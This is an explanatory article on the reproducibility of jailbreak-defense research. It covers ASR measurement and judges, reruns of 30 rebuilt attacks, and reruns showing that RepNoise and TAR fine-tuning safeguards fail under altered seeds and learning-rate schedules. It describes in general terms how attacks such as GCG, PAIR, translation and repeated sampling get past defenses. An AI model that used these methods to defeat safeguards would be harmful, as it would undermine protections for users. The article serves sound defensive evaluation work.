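# How Reproducible Are Published Results on Jailbreak Defenses and Guardrails?

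## What counts as reproducing a result about a jailbreak defense?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to produce content that its developer trained or configured it to refuse. A defense is any change to the model, or to the system around it, that is meant to make jailbreaks fail. Papers on defenses mostly report how often attacks still succeed against the protected model and how much the defense reduces the model's usefulness. Reproducing such a result means getting the same number, or the same conclusion that someone drew from it, a second time. How hard that is depends on how much of the original experiment stays fixed, and jailbreak experiments have many parts that can change.

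Prompt injection is closely related to jailbreaking. An attacker, usually someone other than the user, plants text in a web page, email or other material that the model will read, so that the model acts against the user's wishes. Researchers measure defenses against the two in much the same way, and some defenses target both.

### The main kinds of defense

The easiest defense to apply is adding text to the model's input. An operator can add safety instructions to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message) or attach a protective string to whatever the user types. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) groups both under "input modification". Neither changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone who can prompt a model can try them.

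Safety training changes the model's weights. Developers train the model on human preferences between answers or on curated examples of refusals, and in adversarial training they add attacks to the training data. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) lists the usual complaints that human annotation is expensive, that the training may not carry over to new jailbreaks, and that it can cause over-refusal (refusing or blocking harmless requests).

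*GUARD-SLM* proposes a detector that reads the model's activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. The idea is that a jailbreak whose wording looks innocent may still produce a recognisable pattern in those numbers. Outsiders can't read the activations of a commercial model that is available only over the internet, so they can't add such a detector to it or check someone else's claim about one.

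A guardrail is separate from the model and screens its inputs or outputs, usually with a classifier such as WildGuard or Llama Guard. When it flags something, the user gets a stock refusal instead. *SoK*, a survey of guardrails by Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), also applies the term to activation detectors. The survey defines an attack on a guarded model as successful only if the guardrail lets the prompt or the reply through and the model produces harmful content. A success rate near zero may therefore be due to the guardrail or to the model's own safety training, so Wang and colleagues also measure how many attacks get past the guardrail alone.

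### What lies behind "ASR 0%"

The standard measure of a defense is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as successful. Lower is better for the defense. Something has to do the counting, and that is the judge, the program, model or person that decides whether a reply is a successful jailbreak. In the notation of Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, an attacker with a harmful goal G looks for a prompt P such that

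JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

where LLM(P) is the model's reply. The name "attack success rate" misleads a little. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that an ASR is a fraction of the attacker's goals and not of the attacks, so nine failed attempts and one success on the same request can go into the table as a plain success.

Suppose a paper proposes a new guardrail and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. That might mean a researcher took 50 requests from a public dataset, applied one known attack to each, and sent each result once to the 16-bit version of an 8-billion-parameter model. The researcher might have used the model's default system prompt, set the sampling temperature to zero, cut off every reply after 150 tokens (pieces of words), and found a phrase from a list of refusals in all 50 replies. Another researcher could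 reasonably have made each of these choices differently.

A model's name may not identify the exact version tested. A commercial name covers several dated snapshots, which behave differently. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) gave models a secret key to protect and made 1,000 attack attempts on each. One snapshot of GPT-3.5 Turbo leaked the key in 4.63% of attempts, and another in 16.11%. Open models also behave differently when quantized, which means storing their weights with fewer bits to save memory. One distribution of Llama 2 7B leaked the key in 11.22% of attempts at full precision and 29.59% at 4 bits. Evertz and colleagues also reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. They could not identify the exact model from the details given in 53 of the papers, none of which discussed the problem.

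The text wrapped around the request can also change the result. In *Position*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) ran GCG, a well-known attack that searches automatically for a suffix to add to a request, against Llama 3.1 8B. They tried six setups that a careful researcher might have picked, without changing the model's training. Five kept a system message and differed in such things as the chat template (the formatting that marks who is speaking), numerical precision and which characters the search could use. Across those five, the ASR ranged from 71% to 85%. Dropping the system message lowered it to 47%.

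For the harmful requests, four public collections recur:

- AdvBench is a set of 520 prompts from 2023, written by a language model, with many near-duplicates (24 of them ask for bomb-making instructions).
- HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, has 510 harmful behaviours and a fixed procedure for running attacks on them and judging the replies.
- JailbreakBench pairs 100 harmful behaviours with 100 benign ones on the same topics and keeps an archive of attack prompts and replies.
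- StrongREJECT, by Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, consists of 313 forbidden prompts with checkable answers and a judge that scores how useful a reply would be to the attacker.

Many papers use only part of a prompt collection. Beyer and colleagues found evaluations on 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts, often with little or no record of how the researchers picked them. With samples this small, a measured success rate of zero leaves the true rate uncertain. By the standard confidence interval that Beyer and colleagues use, no successes in 50 prompts is compatible with a true rate as high as about 7%.

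How much a 0% ASR shows depends most on the choice of attack. A static attack stays the same whatever defense is being tested, while an adaptive attack is designed or tuned for that defense. Chao and colleagues note that attacks built against an undefended model and then used on the defended one give only a lower bound on the worst-case ASR. If the imagined paper used only such attacks, its 0% shows only that the worst-case ASR is at least zero, which is true of any system. The worst-case ASR can be much higher than this bound. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks bypass defenses against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. The attack budget, meaning the number of attempts or queries or the amount of computation an attack may use, matters even for a static attack, because when one success per request is enough, further attempts can raise the ASR but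 not lower it.

Sampling temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. HarmBench removes this randomness, so the same prompt always gets the same reply, while Ollama, a popular program for running open models, uses a temperature of 0.8 unless the user changes it. Mazeika and colleagues found that reply length alone could change the ASR by up to 30% under the simple text-matching judges used in earlier work, so they standardized it at 512 tokens.

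Changing only the judge can overturn a result. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.0% when a keyword list counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a language model scored the replies by StrongREJECT's criteria. The researchers examined the 50 final replies from one of the three models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

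A system that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of 0%, so papers also need to test defenses on harmless requests, ideally ones that look dangerous, such as a question about how to stab a balloon so that it pops. A guardrail's false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it wrongly flags. A judge's false positive rate is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes. Papers use the same term for both, so it is worth checking which one a given percentage refers to.

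### Rerunning, rebuilding, and changing the test

A sceptical reader can ask three questions about a reported attack success rate (ASR) of 0%. Does rerunning the authors' own artifacts (code, data, models and logs) give the same number? Do other people get the same number when they rebuild the method and test it under the same settings? Does the defense still stop jailbreaks when the prompts, the judge or the attacker change?

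The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which runs many computer science conferences, calls a result repeatable when the same team can obtain it again. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is "reproduced" when a different team obtains it with the authors' artifacts, and "replicated" when a different team obtains it with artifacts it developed independently. The ACM swapped these last two terms in May 2020, so an older paper with a "replicated" badge passed what is now the test for "reproduced".

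Other fields and authors have their own usage, and some of them still swap the two words. Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar (2024), in *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?*, cite a survey at a computing conference where only 32% of respondents thought they could tell repeatability, reproducibility and replicability apart. Their own scheme cuts more finely than the ACM's:

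| What someone does | ACM term | Term in Desai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The authors rerun their own artifacts | Repeatability | Repeatability |
| Others rerun the authors' artifacts | Reproducibility | Dependent reproducibility |
| Others rebuild the method, same settings | Replicability | Independent reproducibility |
| Others change the prompts, the judge or the attacker | No close match | Direct or conceptual replicability |

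The bottom row matters most for security, but the ACM's vocabulary fits it badly. Replication in the ACM's sense means obtaining the same measurement by another route, whereas testing a defense against an attacker who has studied it produces a new measurement. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by “Reproducible”?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) add a term that covers part of the gap, "adaptability", which concerns running the original code on different data. Of the 101 papers on scientific rigor that they reviewed, only 4.0% dealt mainly with adaptability, against 16.8% for reproducibility in the ACM's sense.

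Rerunning an experiment is often impossible because authors withhold their attack prompts or code, or because they tested a commercial model that has since changed, as Chao and colleagues complain. Chouldechova and colleagues found that even released code often omits the computation of the attack success rate (ASR). Even a faithful rerun does not give an identical result. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) ran one attack three times against the same undefended model, changing only the random seed, and compared which requests the attack succeeded on each time. Agreement averaged 0.62, on a scale where 1 means the same requests every time and 0 means no relation. Grading the same replies a second time changed between 1% and 8% of the verdicts. Reproducing a result therefore has to mean getting the same number within some margin, which few papers state.

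Rebuilding tests whether a paper describes its method well enough for someone else to follow. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks, eight of them from the paper's text alone, using each paper's own dataset, target model, attack settings and definition of success. Keeping these fixed makes the old and new figures comparable, but it also means that a successful rebuild repeats any flaws in the original judge or prompts.

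A study's figures can change without changing its conclusion. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026) studied guards for models that read images as well as text. The researchers ran their whole grid of tests three times, then rebuilt two of their eleven attacks after an audit. The corrected figures differed from the old ones by a median of 1.5 points. The shift went against the defenses, so the paper's negative finding stood.

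The opposite case, in which a rerun reproduces a number that understates the risk, is the dangerous one. Nguyen and colleagues tested the safety training of Llama 2 7B as a defense by sending the model 50 harmful requests in plain words, with no jailbreak. The ASR was 0% under every judge they used, and because they fixed the random seed, anyone who reruns the test with their settings should get 0% again. When they sent each request 100 times at the same temperature, the ASR rose to 50% under the judge with StrongREJECT's criteria and to 100% under the keyword list. The keyword figure is surely too high, because the replies included incoherent and irrelevant text, and the study did not establish how accurate the other judge was. Still, the original 0% covers only one attempt per request, and an attacker can make more.

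## What happens when published experiments are run again?

The largest attempt to repeat published jailbreak experiments covers attacks, not defenses, but it also matters for defenses. Researchers who report a low attack success rate (ASR) for a new defense have usually tested it with someone else's attack, often rewritten to fit their own code, and a faulty copy makes any defense look good.

### Rebuilding thirty attacks

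*Jailbreak Foundry* is a system in which language models do the rebuilding. One model reads the paper, appendices included, and writes a plan that lists the steps of the attack and the default values of its settings. Another writes the program. A third compares the program with the plan line by line, without running it, and asks for changes until nothing is missing or a fixed number of rounds has passed. This took 28 minutes for an average attack. The system then runs the finished program under the paper's own conditions, as far as it can match them, and computes

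gap = rebuilt ASR − reported ASR

in percentage points. Each attack gets one such comparison. Where a paper reports several results, the researchers took the one from its main table for the most recent GPT model.

Averaged over the 30 attacks, the gap is +0.26 points. That sounds almost too good, and it is the wrong number to look at, because attacks that came out too strong cancel attacks that came out too weak. Ignoring the sign, the average gap is 5.7 points, and single gaps run from −16 to +20. (Three of the printed gaps don't equal the difference between the two rates printed beside them. Recomputing them leaves the mean at +0.26 and moves the average size to 5.9.) Eighteen of the 30 rebuilt attacks landed within five points of the published figure. The lay summary of *Jailbreak Foundry* describes the system as "usually matching" the reported rates, which is fair. Six attacks missed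 by more than ten points:

| Attack | Reported ASR | Rebuilt ASR | Gap | Original code available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATA-MLM | 68.0% | 88.0% | +20.0 | Yes |
| SATA-ELP | 48.0% | 64.4% | +16.4 | Yes |
| ISA | 72.0% | 56.0% | −16.0 | Yes |
| JailExpert | 76.0% | 90.0% | +14.0 | Yes |
| ReNeLLM | 58.9% | 72.4% | +13.5 | Yes |
| SCP | 91.8% | 80.0% | −11.8 | No |

Four of these six results are higher than the published ones. SATA-MLM reached 88% instead of the published 68%, which the researchers attribute to better retries that left fewer invalid or refused answers. A stronger attack is useful for building a benchmark, but this result still misses the published number, and by more than any of the results that were too low.

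The procedure also treats low and high scores differently. If a rebuilt attack scored more than ten points below the paper's result, a second, more thorough AI agent looked for the cause, patched the program and ran the test again. The system kept the patched version if it scored at least as high as the old one. Six attacks went through this repair, and their mean gap shrank from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the mean gap across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points, so without the repair it would have been roughly −1.5 instead of +0.26, which is still small. But the system did not recheck the four attacks that scored more than ten points above the paper's result, and looking for errors only in low scores will push the average up.

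The choice of papers also limits how widely the result applies. Only attacks with published results on AdvBench or JailbreakBench were eligible, and the system handles only text attacks that need no access to a model's internals. This excludes GCG and related attacks, which many defense papers use. Half of the 30 reported rates were above 90%, so the rebuilt attacks could not exceed them by much. The researchers only approximated the original conditions for three results, where they replaced human judges with GPT-4o.

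The ASR is also an unreliable test of a good copy, because a close copy can miss the published figure and a cruder one can match it by chance. The researchers rebuilt three attacks again with parts of their system replaced or removed. For ReNeLLM, the full system's copy reached an ASR of 72.4%, well above the published 58.9%, while the copy made without a planning step reached 58.0%. Yet when the researchers manually compared the full system's copy with the original code, they found that the prompts were nearly word for word the same and the core logic was intact. The differences they found were small, such as a fixed sampling temperature where the original draws a new one for each call.

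In the same experiment, the result depended heavily on which model planned the rebuilding. Switching the planning model to Kimi K2.5 cut the attack success rate of GTA, an elaborate multi-turn attack, from 100% to 46%. A researcher who had seen only the 46% version might well have concluded that the published result was exaggerated or that the target model was fairly safe.

Access to the original code also makes a large difference. The eight attacks that the system rebuilt from the paper's text alone came out 4.5 points too low on average, and the 22 with code came out about 2 points too high. This comparison is loose because the two groups contain different attacks. In a more direct test, the system rebuilt the same five attacks both ways. Their mean ASR was 66.5% from the text alone and 86.3% from text plus code, compared with the 77.0% reported in the papers. GTA reached about 51% from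 the text and 100% with the code. The code mostly supplied mundane details that the papers left out, such as default values and output formats. The system read this code but never ran it, so even the 22 attacks with code are not reruns of the original artifacts.

With those reservations, the result is encouraging. All 30 attacks still worked when someone else built them, and the largest drop in success rate was from 72% to 56%. But a success rate reproduced on one model can't be assumed to hold on another. When the researchers ran all 30 attacks against ten models with one dataset and one judge, one attack had a success rate of 0% on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and 100% on Alibaba's Qwen3-14B.

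### Rerunning two defenses

*Jailbreak Foundry* leaves defenses for future work. An older defense is often tested for the second time as a baseline in a paper that proposes a newer one, so it is hard to say how many published defenses anyone has independently rerun. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) made reruns the main subject of *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They repeated the tests of two published defenses, using the developers' own models and code.

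Both defenses address a threat other than jailbreak prompts. Anyone can download an open-weight model and train it further (fine-tuning), and a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can remove ordinary safety training. The model then complies with plain harmful requests, so the attacker needs no clever prompt. This case does not directly show that a guardrail or a protective system prompt would do as badly if someone reran its tests, but the way the tests went wrong is relevant to those defenses too.

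RepNoise (Representation Noising) trains a model so that its internal activations on harmful questions and answers resemble random noise, in the hope that later training will have nothing to build on. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. TAR starts in a similar way, then simulates short fine-tuning attacks during its own training and adjusts the weights so that those attacks make little progress. Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 training steps.

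The main measure for TAR is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Guessing gives a score of 25%. An unprotected Llama 3 8B model gets about 70% on the biology questions, and a model with a durable safeguard should stay near 25% even after an attack.

Qi and colleagues first reproduced RepNoise's published results using the developers' model, code, data and scoring. The original code had almost no randomness, because it presented the training examples in a fixed order and always chose the most likely next word when answering. They then shuffled the training examples, changing nothing else, and did five runs with different random seeds. The published result fell within the range of these runs. But at two of the three learning rates tested (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights), the worst of the five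 runs left the protected model about as harmful as an unprotected Llama 2 model.

The results for TAR were similar. The original paper reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the third brought accuracy up to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with the original code. The published figures again fell within the range of those runs, but the best run of every attack exceeded 60% accuracy.

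Both published results therefore reproduce, and both defenses fail. An attacker can train the model several times and keep the best result, so the average run matters less than the worst one for the defender. If each run breaks the defense with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n runs breaks it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack succeeds on 20% of runs, a single test run will miss it four times out of five, but an attacker who makes five runs has about a two in three chance of success.

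#### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues then repeated the attacks using a standard training program from the company Hugging Face instead of each team's own code. With the settings otherwise the same, the attacks succeeded more consistently, and the RepNoise model became as vulnerable as the unprotected one.

A flaw in the RepNoise code may explain part of this. Fine-tuning on harmful answers should train the model to predict only the answers, but the original code also trained it to predict the questions and the padding, the filler that brings short examples up to a common length. This diverted some of the simulated attack's training away from the harmful answers. Qi and colleagues also found that 75.3% of the test examples appeared in the data used for training the defense and for attacking it. Because the overlap affected both the defense and the attack, it is hard to say which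 one it favored.

Changing the learning rate schedule of an attack was enough to defeat TAR more reliably. One of the original attacks raised the learning rate gradually over the first 30 steps and then held it constant. Qi and colleagues raised it over 100 steps and then decreased it. Their attack used about the same amount of computation but worked nearly every time, while the original sometimes failed.

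They found the reason by watching the training. When someone starts to fine-tune a TAR model, the first gradients (the signals that tell the training program which way to move the weights) are enormous. The weights jump too far, and the attack wrecks the model before it can recover any knowledge. A slower start avoids the jump. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, give a piece of theory that fits this. For a simple bowl-shaped loss whose steepest curvature is σ, a training step with learning rate η lowers the loss if

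0 < η < 2/σ

A defense that makes the curvature very high will therefore defeat an attacker who uses an ordinary learning rate, but the attacker can choose a smaller one. The loss of a real language model isn't bowl-shaped, so this is an illustration, not a proof. But it suggests why testing a defense against a few fixed training schedules is weak evidence that it will stop an attacker who can pick any schedule.

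Tamirisa and colleagues reported one weakness in the original TAR paper, though a reader could easily miss it. They found that fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, largely broke TAR, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this. But only two of the 28 attacks in the original paper used LoRA, and the main table gave the average over all 28. Twenty of the 28 were variations of one approach on one dataset. This average depends on how many versions of each attack the researchers happened to include, and a real attacker wouldn't choose among them at random.

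#### What the tests had left out

The first released TAR model's accuracy on the biology questions also rose, from about 25% to over 45%, when Qi and colleagues added the model's usual chat formatting and read its full answers. So the model still had the knowledge before anyone fine-tuned it further.

Fine-tuning on harmless data also suggested that the defenses had not removed the harmful knowledge, since training on unrelated text shouldn't bring back knowledge that is gone. A hundred harmless examples restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to answer harmful questions. When Qi and colleagues trained the TAR model on the material that the defense was supposed to leave untouched, its score on the weapons-related biology questions largely recovered.

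The tests had also missed side effects. A second TAR model withstood the change of formatting, but it often answered basic biology questions with nonsense. It scored 4.8% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the original Llama model. It was also more likely to answer ordinary harmful requests. On the HEx-PHI benchmark, the share of responses rated most harmful rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. This result is relevant to jailbreaks because a safeguard against fine-tuning had weakened the refusals that jailbreak defenses rely on.

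#### What the TAR developers found

Tamirisa and colleagues looked into the discrepancies and revised their paper to report two faults. The first was that a dataset they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities while building TAR contained a good deal of the material the model was supposed to lose. They cleaned the dataset and retrained, which produced the second model.

The second fault was in the data loading. Tamirisa and colleagues had intended to vary the order of the training examples, but a component of the Hugging Face software silently replaced their random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks used only orders that TAR had already encountered in training. Reading the paper wouldn't have revealed this, and rerunning the original code would have repeated it. Somebody discovered the fault by changing the shuffling and getting a different result.

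With the fault corrected, Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same variation that Qi and colleagues had reported at 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. The defense held steady across different orders up to 500 steps. The revised paper uses 500 steps as its default, reduces the number of attacks in the biology setting to 26, and runs each attack with three seeds. Average accuracy after the attacks is 35.2%, compared with 31.3% in the first version, though the two sets of attacks differ slightly. The revised claim is narrower and better supported. However, the result is still averaged over both seeds and attacks, and Qi and colleagues recommend reporting the worst run.

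Tamirisa and colleagues had also tested RepNoise as a baseline. Once the models had been fine-tuned on harmful conversations, jailbreak attacks from HarmBench succeeded 74.5% of the time against the RepNoise model and 72.5% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training. This is consistent with Qi and colleagues' finding that RepNoise offers little protection. But the RepNoise model was a Llama 2 and the other a Llama 3, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of the defense, and the comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Much of the second-hand evidence about older defenses will have similar weaknesses.

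### Why results on commercial models are hard to rerun

Qi and colleagues could do all this because the weights of both TAR models remained available for download. They tested the old and new models side by side and showed that a problem in the old one was gone from the new one. If a company offers a model only over the internet, outsiders can make this comparison only while the company keeps the old version running.

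A company can change the model behind a name without announcing it. It can add a filter in front of the model or train it to refuse a newly published attack. Dated snapshots help, but companies retire them, and a rerun on another snapshot can give very different results, as Evertz and colleagues found with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Quantization causes similar trouble with open models, but an author can specify exactly which file to download. Vague model names were one of nine pitfalls in Evertz and colleagues' review. Across all nine, the reviewed papers discussed only 15.7% of the occurrences.

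*Jailbreak Foundry* ran into several of these difficulties. One attack depended on a helper model whose provider was unavailable, so the rebuilt version used GPT-4o mini instead. The main results identify most of the target models only as GPT-4 or GPT-4o. PAIR, an attack published in October 2023, had a reported ASR of 62% on GPT-4 and reached 64% in the rebuild more than two years later. The similar results could mean that both the attack and the model had stayed the same, or that the model had become harder to attack and the new program was better than the old one.

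Even an unchanged model sometimes gives a different reply to the same prompt at a sampling temperature of zero, because a provider's servers process many users' requests together and the grouping can affect rounding in the arithmetic. For this reason, *Jailbreak Foundry* treats its gaps as estimates, although it used fixed seeds where the provider allowed them. The effect may be small across a hundred prompts, but researchers still can't expect the exact match they could get with open weights, a fixed seed and the same hardware and software.

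Drift can make a defense seem to reproduce even when it no longer adds much protection. For example, a paper might report that a protective system prompt lowers the ASR on a commercial model from 60% to 10%, and a rerun of the protected setup two years later might give 8%. If the company has improved the model's own safety training in the meantime, the ASR without the prompt could now be 12%, which would mean the defense's benefit has fallen from 50 percentage points to 4. Only a new measurement of the undefended model would show this, so a rerun of a defense on a commercial model should always include one.

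The archive of attack prompts that Chao and colleagues keep for JailbreakBench is a partial remedy, because later researchers can send a model exactly the same text instead of rebuilding the attack. This removes the kind of doubt that surrounds the SATA and ReNeLLM figures, but researchers still can't repeat a test on a model that has been retired. The benchmark's designers also deliberately made it possible to run it entirely on cloud-based models, so many more researchers can use it without their own graphics processors. If the cloud model is commercial, though, the results can change when the provider alters it.

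## How much do the choice of attacks and the attack budget change the result?

Suppose two research groups test the same defense on the same model with the same attack. Each draws 50 harmful requests from a large pool, and the attack would succeed on exactly 10% of that pool. One group counts three successes and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 6%. The other counts eight and reports 16%. Neither result would be unusual, since about a quarter of such tests would find three successes or fewer, and about one in eight would find eight or more.

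Besides chance, results differ between papers because the papers use different attacks, allow different numbers of attempts and make small technical choices that few readers notice. Any of these can change the attack success rate (ASR) by much more than ten points.

### How much 50 or 100 requests can show

Beyer and colleagues, whose review turned up evaluations on 40 to 159 requests, work out the uncertainty for a test with 75 successes in 150. The measured rate is 50%, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. When an attack never succeeds in n requests, the upper end of the same two-sided interval is

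1 − 0.025^(1/n)

Doubling the sample from 50 requests to 100 lowers this limit from 7.1% to 3.6%, and using all 313 requests in StrongREJECT would lower it to 1.2%. To rule out a true rate of 1%, a researcher would need 368 requests with no successes.

Even these intervals are too narrow. The formula treats the requests as independent random draws, but AdvBench contains near-duplicates. The formula also leaves out the randomness in the model's replies.

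Comparing two defenses takes even more data. If one defense lets 5 of 50 attacks through and another lets 10 through, a standard two-sample test gives a p-value of 0.16, meaning that two equally good defenses would differ at least this much about one time in six. Beyer and colleagues found a similar problem in a well-known OpenAI paper, which reported that o1 refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than rival models. Reading the numbers off a chart, they estimated that o1 answered 232 of 250 harmless prompts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222. The p-value was 0.12, so the public data alone did not support the claim about harmless requests. They accept the overall claim because OpenAI also used larger internal datasets. Their test does not account for both models being given the same prompts. A paired test might have detected a difference, but it needs the result for each prompt,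 which papers rarely publish.

### One attempt or many

Two papers can also count the same replies differently. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* gives formulas for four versions of the ASR. Below, D is the number of harmful requests, and I is 1 when an attempt succeeds and 0 when it fails.

With N attempts at each request, the average ASR is the share of all attempts that succeed:

average ASR = Σ_d Σ_n I(d, n) / (D × N)

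The ASR over N attempts counts a request as broken if at least one attempt succeeds:

ASR@N = Σ_d max_n I(d, n) / D

Some attacks come in V variants, such as several templates or languages. The ensemble ASR counts a request as broken if any variant works:

ensemble ASR = Σ_d max_v I(d, v) / D

The last version fixes the number of queries per request and lets each attack divide them between variants and repeats:

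ASR under a budget = Σ_d max_(n,v) I(d, n, v) / D, where N × V = budget

With a budget of 36 queries, an attack with three variants runs each variant 12 times, and an attack with nine variants runs each one four times.

If every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the average ASR is 5%. The chance of at least one success in 36 attempts is

1 − 0.95^36 = 84%

So one paper could report 5% and another 84% for the same defense, from the same replies, without either making an error.

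Real models don't follow this calculation closely. *CASCADE* includes a baseline in which the researchers sent each of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests repeatedly to six undefended models, with no jailbreak and at a sampling temperature of 1. The table sets the results beside the calculation:

| Attempts per request | Calculated, at 5% per attempt | Vicuna 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Average of six models |
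|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 58% | 16% | 23% |
| 15 | 54% | 83% | 22% | 30% |
| 36 | 84% | 94% | 26% | 34% |
| 80 | 98% | 98% | 27% | 37% |

ASR in the Llama column levels off early. If every request had the same chance of success, 16% after five attempts would imply about 94% after 80, but the measured rate was 27%. Probably a few requests succeed easily and most almost never do. An ASR for one number of attempts therefore can't be converted to another number without the results for each request.

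Chouldechova and colleagues found the same thing when they varied the decoding settings, which control how a model picks its words, for two Llama 2 models. The average success rate of a single attempt stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the ASR over 49 attempts rose with temperature, because at higher temperatures more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

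In the *CASCADE* tests, three famous jailbreaks that ask the model to play a persona succeeded on at most 1% of requests against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the plain requests without a jailbreak, with the same budget of five queries, succeeded on 7% for GPT-4o and 5% for Claude Sonnet 4. A defense paper that relied on those old jailbreaks would therefore have reported a lower ASR than one that used no attack.

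### Different attacks on the same defense

In *Bag of Tricks*, Xu, Liu and Liu (2024) introduced the benchmark JailTrickBench and ran seven attacks against six defenses on Vicuna 13B and Llama 2 7B. Both models are now old, so the attack success rates are weak evidence about current systems. But the researchers held the model, the requests and the judge fixed while they changed the attack, which is hard to find elsewhere.

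One of the defenses, RPO (Robust Prompt Optimization), adds a protective string to the user's prompt. On Vicuna 13B, with 50 requests from AdvBench, the ASR against RPO was 0% for two of the attacks, 20% for GCG and 60% for GPTFuzz, which repeatedly rewrites known jailbreak templates. Against another defense, which wraps the prompt in reminders to behave responsibly, the ASR ranged from 8% to 88% across the attacks. Two groups that each tested only one attack could have reached opposite conclusions about either defense.

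One of the attacks that RPO reduced to 0% had succeeded on only 18% of requests without any defense, so RPO had little to block. It lowered GPTFuzz's ASR from 92% to 60%. On Llama 2, it raised the ASR of an attack called AutoDAN from 32% to 54%.

The choice of requests may also have mattered in at least one case. SmoothLLM is a defense that sends the model several randomly altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the replies. On Vicuna 13B, it cut the ASR of GPTFuzz from 92% to 4% on the AdvBench requests, but only from 93% to 84% on 100 requests from another set, MaliciousInstruct. The difference is far too large to be sampling error, though it may not come from the requests. The 84% is identical to the figure printed for a different defense, and the two defenses also match under the study's other judge. For another attack, PAIR, the MaliciousInstruct results with SmoothLLM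 equal those with no defense, again under both judges. These matches could be coincidences, or somebody may have copied a number or left the defense switched off. Finding out would require the raw replies.

The choice of attack can change the result even when the budgets are equal. In *CASCADE*, two attacks each had 15 queries per request against undefended Llama 2. One used a ready-made template from another research group and succeeded on 2% of requests. The other used five suffixes from an automatic search and succeeded on 97%. On Claude Sonnet 4 the order reversed, with 44% for the template and 2% for the suffixes. This is partly because three of the five suffixes came from a search on Llama 2 and none came from a search on Claude.

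### Different settings of the same attack

The same attack on the same model can give different results depending on the setup. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack had a 77% success rate in their reference setup. Among the five setups with a system message, the rate was lowest (71%) when they stored the weights in 8 bits instead of 16, and highest (85%) when they switched to the chat template in Hugging Face's software.

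They ran these tests on 100 requests, so their warning about small samples applies here. The difference between 77% and 85% has a p-value of about 0.15 by the test they used on OpenAI's results. Some of the spread among the five setups may be due to luck in GCG's random search, but the drop to 47% without a system message is much too large to be explained that way.

A mistake that is easy to miss had an effect nearly as large. Llama 2 begins each reply with a token that stands for a space and disappears when software displays the text. GCG reached an ASR of 91% against Llama 2 7B after 250 steps when the program accounted for this token and 63% when it didn't. A researcher with the faulty program could test a useless defense, measure 63%, compare it with a published 91% for the undefended model, and conclude that the defense helps.

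Xu and colleagues also tested adding a system prompt with a safety reminder, which cut AutoDAN's ASR from 28% to 0% on Llama 2 7B and from 90% to 64% on Vicuna 7B. In Beyer and colleagues' test, the ASR fell when they removed a system prompt. The two prompts served different purposes, so the results don't conflict. But papers have to print the system prompt they used, because adding one could raise or lower the ASR depending on what it says.

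PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request after each refusal, and its success depends heavily on that model. In the JailTrickBench tests, its ASR was 8% with Vicuna 13B as the attacker and 30% with GPT-4. PAIR's designers used Vicuna, so anyone who copies that choice today will be testing a defense against a very weak attacker.

#### How much budget an attack gets

Xu and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 4% for GCG at a budget of 150 and 26% at 750. They called the effect of the budget on PAIR marginal. PAIR's success rate was 12%, 16%, 8%, 4% and 10% as the budget grew from 20 to 100 queries. Those are six, eight, four, two and five successes out of 50 requests, too few to show a trend.

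A later study, *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026), found that PAIR's ASR rose from 24% after one round of rewriting to 69% after three. These figures are for the best of PAIR's three standard templates, tested on Mistral 7B with 100 requests from HarmBench. Most of the benefit of extra rounds may come in the first few, though the earlier study used different models and requests.

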